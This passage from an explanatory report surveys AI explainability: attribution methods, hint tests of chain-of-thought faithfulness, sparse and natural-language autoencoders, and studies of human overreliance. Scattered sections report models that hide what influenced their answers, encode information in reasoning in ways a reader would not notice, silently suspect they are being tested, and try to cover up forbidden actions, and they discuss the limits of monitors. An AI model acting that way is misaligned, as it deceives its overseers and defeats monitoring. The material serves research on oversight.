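Many of these methods and tests share a weakness because removing part of an input creates an example unlike those the model was trained on. A photograph with grey holes or a sentence with missing words may lower the model's output even if the missing part was unimportant. Madsen and colleagues argue that the measured effect reflects how the model behaves outside its training data rather than what the removed part contributed. Deletion tests can't reveal this problem because they remove parts of the input in the same way.

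Tabular data has the same problem. SHAP programs often replace each feature separately, which can combine an income of 15,000 with a rent of 40,000. They could instead draw the missing values from people who resemble the applicant. But then rent can get a share of the prediction even if the model ignores it, because rent helps predict income. A developer looking for faults in a model will usually prefer the first approach, since it gives no share to features the model doesn't use.

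Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested methods for identifying the pixels that matter most to an image model. They removed the pixels each method picked from all the training images and retrained the model, so that it had seen images with gaps before being tested on them. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But the retrained model may have learned to use other pixels, so the test doesn't fully establish which ones the original model relied on.

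Another remedy is to fill the gap with real words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could stand in the gap, weighted by how likely the model considers it there. A token's score is

log( probability of the response with the token / probability with the token unknown )

If the probability is 0.60 with the token and 0.15 without it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, but an exact calculation must cover the model's whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts.

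Madsen and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Steerling-8B, the language model they built around named concepts, learned by filling in blanks, so a blank is a normal input for it. This makes removing words a fairer experiment, but it doesn't help every method. Integrated gradients follow a line between the baseline and the real words, and most points on that line don't correspond to any word. When Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the version of Steerling-8B that follows instructions, the sum of the shares still missed the true change by 13% after 2,048 steps. Training with blanks also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

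### What changes for generated text

A classifier gives one output, but a language model generates one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. In Nguyen's example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and answers "Le chien est noir". Much of the credit for helping the model predict "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if the method counts earlier output as input, because those words make an adjective likely. To find which word of the request led to "noir", the same method can be limited to the words of the request, and it then gives the credit to "black".

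Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 short factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the standing instructions 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting markers, mostly to a meaningless one at the start of the text. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed so that only the prompt could receive attribution, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt words changed.

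A developer who confuses the two questions can end up looking for the wrong fault. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the attribution method gives most of the credit to the words just before it. The developer may conclude that the source document played no part, although a misleading sentence in the document may have started the error. To find out, the developer would have to hold the preceding summary text fixed and divide the credit among the parts of the document.

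Holding the earlier output fixed also hides indirect influence. Suppose an assistant tells a parent, "26 pounds is 11.8 kilograms, so the limit is 177 milligrams." Once the model has written "11.8 kilograms", it can calculate 177 without using the question again, so "26 pounds" may get almost no credit for the answer, even though the whole calculation depends on it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) lists several recent methods that follow this indirect influence through the generated words. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also argue that methods based on a simple weighted sum miss much of how generated text depends on what came before. Their method adds second-order effects, such as when two words matter only in combination, and they report that it is more faithful than existing methods.

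ContextCite removes retrieved passages and measures the probability of the original answer. It scores the whole answer at once, so it doesn't have to choose a single word to explain. People without access to a model's gradients or probabilities can only change the prompt and compare the answers. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, does this with a version of LIME that measures how much the output's meaning changes. The comparison has to be chosen carefully. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), methods that only match words scored higher on one measure of similarity because the sentences they selected shared words with the output.

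### Turning attributions into prose

A list such as "last week's use +0.23, week of the year −0.15" means little to most people, so developers have begun to ask language models to put it into words. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of this process affect the quality of the explanations. Four models forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Three language models then explained the forecasts for three different weeks, using up to eight kinds of prompt and either SHAP values, LIME weights or no attributions. Two language models graded the 660 explanations from 1 to 5.

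The accuracy grade measured whether the prose matched the information that the writer had received. These are the averages:

| What varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attributions: LIME | 4.57 |
| Attributions: SHAP | 4.53 |
| Attributions: none | 4.49 |
| Writer: GPT-4o | 4.73 |
| Writer: DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 |
| Writer: Llama-3-8B | 4.18 |

The choice of writer made a clear difference, but the small differences between the three kinds of attribution could be due to chance. Attributions improved only the grade for usefulness to experts, from 3.78 to about 3.95. Asking the writer to reason step by step didn't help overall, and a plain instruction did almost as well as the best method at a seventh of the cost.

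The accuracy grade doesn't measure faithfulness. If SHAP gives the wrong feature the largest share, an explanation that accurately repeats the mistake can still get full marks. The high grades for explanations written without attributions are more worrying. Their writers had the forecast, the input values and the model's past accuracy, but not how the model had used the inputs. They could still write that cold weather had raised the forecast, which is plausible whether or not the model used the season.

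SARIMAX is a traditional statistical model whose coefficients people can read, but the explanations of its forecasts got the lowest grades when no model had attributions (4.10 on average, compared with 4.39 for the best black-box model). Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have seen less text that explains such coefficients in everyday words. All of these results come from one household, and the graders were language models, one of which also wrote explanations. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone to judge a forecast.

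## Asking a model for its reasons and reading its internal activity

Attribution methods return numbers, but anyone can ask a language model to explain its reasons in words. Suppose the parent's assistant writes "26 pounds is 11.8 kilograms, and 11.8 × 15 is 177" before giving the dose. This is a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. If the assistant gives the dose first and the parent asks why, it may write the same sentence as an explanation.

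A chain of thought can affect the answer because it comes first, while an explanation written after the answer can't. Neither is sure to be faithful to how the model got its answer. The model may have computed 177 before it wrote any reasoning, and a later explanation may still correctly describe how it got there.

### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence that the researchers know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used it as follows:

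1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, switches to the hinted option on 80 of them, and mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases. The hint's influence rate is 80/500, or 16%, and the faithfulness rate is 20/80, or 25%. Some switches may be unrelated to the hint, since small changes in wording can change an answer. If 10 of the 60 switches where the model didn't mention the hint would have happened anyway, the faithfulness rate is 20/70, or 29%.

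Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. This made models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer chain of thought is not more likely to be faithful.

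Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Two automatic methods graded the reasoning. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained a listed phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other LLM judges.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
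|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods disagree. A model can mention the professor, argue for C on other grounds, and pass the phrase search without stating that the professor's view decided its answer. Claude's question is closer to what faithfulness means, but it requires a harder judgment, and Young did not have people label cases by hand to check which method was right.

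With Claude as the grader, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained little of the difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with this grader but first with the other method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A faithfulness rate depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

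Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

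The test covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so a model could report every hint and still misreport every other influence on its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that hints should change fewer answers as models improve, which would leave fewer cases to count. In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

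### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A hint is easy enough to use that the model can pick C because the professor picked it, without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. But if a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and leaving it out would make the answer worse.

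Researchers can test this by tampering with the text. In the dosing example, they might change "11.8 kilograms" to "12.8 kilograms" and let the model continue. The answer would change from 177 to 192 if the model used the written figure, and stay at 177 if it didn't. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. They found that the reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

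Safety teams also don't need an account of every influence on a model. A monitor that looks for a plan to break into a server can work if the plan appears in the text, even if the text omits other influences. Young mentions this argument, but also mentions work showing that models can encode information in a chain of thought in ways a human reader wouldn't notice.

The argument gets weaker as models need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

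### Do self-explanations help predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for taking a model's explanations seriously. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, they argue, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

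gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.25 = 24%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Using real cases avoided patients with medically impossible combinations of symptoms. Each model's own explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger models. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

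Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Whether this measures faithfulness is debatable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses a similar test with human users, treats prediction as a measure of an explanation's usefulness. An explanation can help with prediction and still be wrong about the computation. If it names one symptom but the model relied on another that nearly always accompanies it, the predictor's guesses will still improve. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were also language models, and the questions all had two possible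 answers, so the gains may not carry over to a doctor reading a paragraph of advice.

### Breaking internal activity into features

Researchers with access to a model's internals can read its activity directly instead of relying on what it writes. The probes that detect likely errors do this, but each tests for something chosen in advance, and Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can find information the model never uses. When researchers train a model with concepts, they name parts of its activity from the start, but in an ordinary model they have to find those parts first.

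The individual units of a network are an obvious place to look, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, a pattern spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. The procedure has four steps:

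1. Record activations. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the list of numbers x that one layer produces at each token.
2. Train the autoencoder. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its entry zⱼ.
3. Name the features. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements".
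4. Change a feature, let the model continue, and see whether its output changes as the name predicts.

In a common version, training minimises

‖x − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding x, and the λ term is a penalty for using many features. Suppose x is (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both are exact, so training favours the single feature, but the model doesn't necessarily use the shorter description.

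An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to describe, so researchers automate both writing the descriptions and scoring them, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In a typical scoring test, another language model has to tell 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 that don't, using only the feature's description, and guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

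One test for step 4 is to take a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replace the values of some of the "Paris" features with their values for "Tokyo". If the edit is clean, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there.

### Random features that score nearly as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good scores on such tests show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active, recovered 43%.

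With a real model, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while holding part of each one at or near random values. They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the feature names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
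| Detecting a known concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rebuilding and editing scores come from a version whose directions were only partly random, since they could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. When the directions stayed completely random, rebuilding fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. Concept detection was much less affected, and at one setting random and trained directions both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The result therefore casts more doubt on the detection test than on the other three.

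Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They say an autoencoder that clearly beat the baselines would provide stronger evidence of real features.

A more radical view is that the autoencoder is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image model whose late layers looked incoherent. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this view as a working hypothesis. It fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, that many units in ordinary networks have short descriptions, but such units still need the test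 in step 4.

### Translating activations into text

A feature name is only a label, and a reader may have to piece together dozens of them. Other methods train a language model to describe the activity in sentences. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open questions about another model's activations, which requires training examples where researchers already have an answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study:

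1. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, researchers can't directly check whether a text description of an activation is correct, because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. Instead, they measure how well the activation can be reconstructed from the text. The score is 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation), so errors of 0.3 and 1.0 give a score of 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

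The two copies could score well by developing a private code, so a high score alone wouldn't make the descriptions trustworthy. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activity already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The edit worked only about half the time, with the model ending the line in "mouse" or "house",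 and some of the lines were garbled.

The most convincing check of the descriptions came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the team then found such examples. Descriptions that were merely plausible probably wouldn't have led the team to them.

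### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular claim was true. These results all concern claims about the text, which readers can check against the text itself, unlike claims about what the model was "thinking". The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

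Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 7 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting a suspicion that the model never wrote down. The rate was 4% (2 of 50) in ordinary coding sessions. But in a blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

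They had to sample because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs less computation, using a single fixed calculation at each layer to read out words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present this result as preliminary.

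### A change of priorities at Anthropic

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

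Part of the reason is that models now misbehave in ways that someone has to investigate, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. A description that gets the theme right but the details wrong can still give an investigator a useful lead, as it did with the Russian answers. But a monitor that decides on its own whether to stop a model needs to be right much more often. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

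## Testing whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be faithful without helping the person who reads it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. The most important mistake here is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output.

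### What a test has to compare

A sound test assigns people at random to three groups. One does the task alone, one sees the AI's answers, and one sees the answers with explanations. The researchers also score the AI by itself, since otherwise they can't tell whether people using it do better than it does. They also need to score people separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

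Suppose two groups each review 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. Reviewers can accept an output or replace it with their own answer. A wrong output counts as repaired if the replacement is right.

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs repaired (of 20) | 5 | 2 |
| Right answers at the end (of 100) | 81 | 81 |
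| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |

The explanations led people to accept more outputs, both right and wrong. People kept three more right outputs but corrected three fewer wrong ones, so a test that reported only the final accuracy would find that the explanations made no difference. If the outputs were doses for children, the group that saw explanations would have let through four more wrong doses.

Final accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. If the AI were right 95 times out of 100, and both groups accepted right answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates as before, the first group would get about 91.5 right and the second about 94.3. The second group would do better because it accepts nearly every answer and nearly every answer is right, but the AI alone would get 95.

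Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in several earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help from an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone reached 87%, so letting it decide without people would have been more accurate.

A high rate of overreliance isn't always a sign of bad judgment. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for that person to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to measure whether people defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. That seems a fairer way to judge the reviewer, but a hospital would still want to know how many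 wrong doses its reviewers approved.

### Apartment prices and a formula people could see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a transparent model better than a black box. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain a difference between the groups.

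People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have improved their own estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to those of an ordinary American town.

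Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this by adding a note about the unusual layout to some screens, and the difference between the formula and the black box nearly disappeared.

This doesn't refute the case for transparent models, because the specialists who spotted the asthma problem in the pneumonia model had studied it at length. The people pricing apartments were members of the public who worked through one case after another. But the apartment result does mean that a model can be readable enough for its developers to debug and still make its users worse at spotting mistakes.

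### When people and the AI are about equally good

Bansal and colleagues wanted a setting where people would not do well by blindly trusting or blindly distrusting the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, with the AI getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

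Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlights scored 88%. People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't significantly improve their scores on any of them.

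This is because explaining the AI's choice on the beer reviews and logic questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most of those mistakes were easy to see, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less.

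Better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but people who saw these did not do significantly better than people who saw the automatic highlights.

### Mazes, and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that people accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort, and that an explanation gives people no reason to check if checking it is as much work as doing the task. They tested this on 731 people with a simulated AI that predicted which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

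The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly quick. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right, up" removed the benefit, because people had to trace every step themselves. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each right answer instead of one cent, so people apparently weigh the effort against the reward.

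In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But the group was small, and the task made explanations unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with an error that anyone could see. In contrast, an AI that misjudges a loan application may give reasons with no visible fault.

Fok and Weld generalized this idea, arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If the parent asking about the dose for a 26-pound child is told "The child's weight had the most influence on this answer", the explanation could be faithful, but it gives the parent nothing to check. The parent could check "26 pounds is 11.8 kilograms, and 11.8 × 15 is 177" on a calculator in a few seconds. That explanation would be just as useful if the model had copied the dose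 from a web page and produced the calculation only afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, although it matters for finding faults in the model.

Whether an explanation lets people check an answer also depends on the question. Showing one path to an exit proves that the exit can be reached. To prove that it is the nearest of three exits, the AI would have to show the shortest path to each. Some answers can't be checked with any explanation. For example, nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay a loan in five years.

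As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies:

| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Tasks | Did people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The perfect split is impressive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. Knowing that an explanation helped could have influenced their judgment of whether it allowed verification. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers set the difficulty of checking in advance and predicted what would happen.

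The thesis does account for the results of the two earlier experiments. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted phrases could save them very little time. The phrases that support a wrong verdict also look much like those that support a right one. The apartment formula let people check the model's arithmetic, but not whether the apartment was worth the total.

### Explanations written by language models

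A language model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's verdict and explanation. People given the explanations worked faster than those using search and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages the search found.

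Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers to general knowledge questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Listing sources reduced reliance on the wrong answers, and so did an inconsistency in the explanation, such as two statements that couldn't both be true. People can easily notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject, so this fits Fok and Weld's thesis well.

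*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation that users of reasoning models now see. High school graduates, in groups of about 25, judged a model's answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of them could have solved the questions themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

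| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it also helped people tell them apart. The summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With only about 100 judgments of wrong answers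 in each group, chance could shift any of these percentages by 10 points.

More worryingly, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, but the actual chain of thought in only 57%. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered, so they could not have shown how the AI got there. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong.

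Neither this study nor the other 2026 experiment described below used a model close to today's best. Testing people with an AI that is wrong half the time is also a poor way to learn how they would check one that is wrong a few times in a hundred, because people who have seen fifty right answers in a row may read the next explanation much less carefully than these participants did.

### Pooling hundreds of experiments

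In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each effect using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

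People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, on each of which the AI was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

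Human review has tended to lower accuracy on tasks that AI systems do better than people. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more of the work will fall into this group, which is a problem for the idea of using people as a safeguard.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis covering only generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026, it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself.

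This time, gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. But explanations that only persuade people to accept more from a stronger AI would also produce this result, as in the example with 95 right outputs. The studies also differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

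### How people read confidence and sources

People use an answer's style to judge its reliability. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

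Confidence scores also affect whether people rely on an AI. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research. They used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts helps only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, and even then people can't tell which of several equally confident answers is wrong. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that, for this reason, confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions.

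Sources seem to influence people partly just by being present. Warren and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' study, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time, yet the presence of sources still reduced overreliance. The researchers had made sure that the sources were good, but citations in real answers often fail to support the statements they are attached to, so a reader reassured by an unopened link may be worse off.

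Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, one click away, and people behaved very differently. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 people never opened any. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. They did affect how much people read:

| What people saw | Opened all the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
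|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

This supports Fok and Weld's argument, because people checked the evidence when it was easy to check. It also suggests that some people treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence. However, the study's setup probably encouraged reading, because participants had up to five minutes for each claim, had nothing else to do, and could ask for more research without penalty. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, which are easy to fake.

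### Remedies and what they cost

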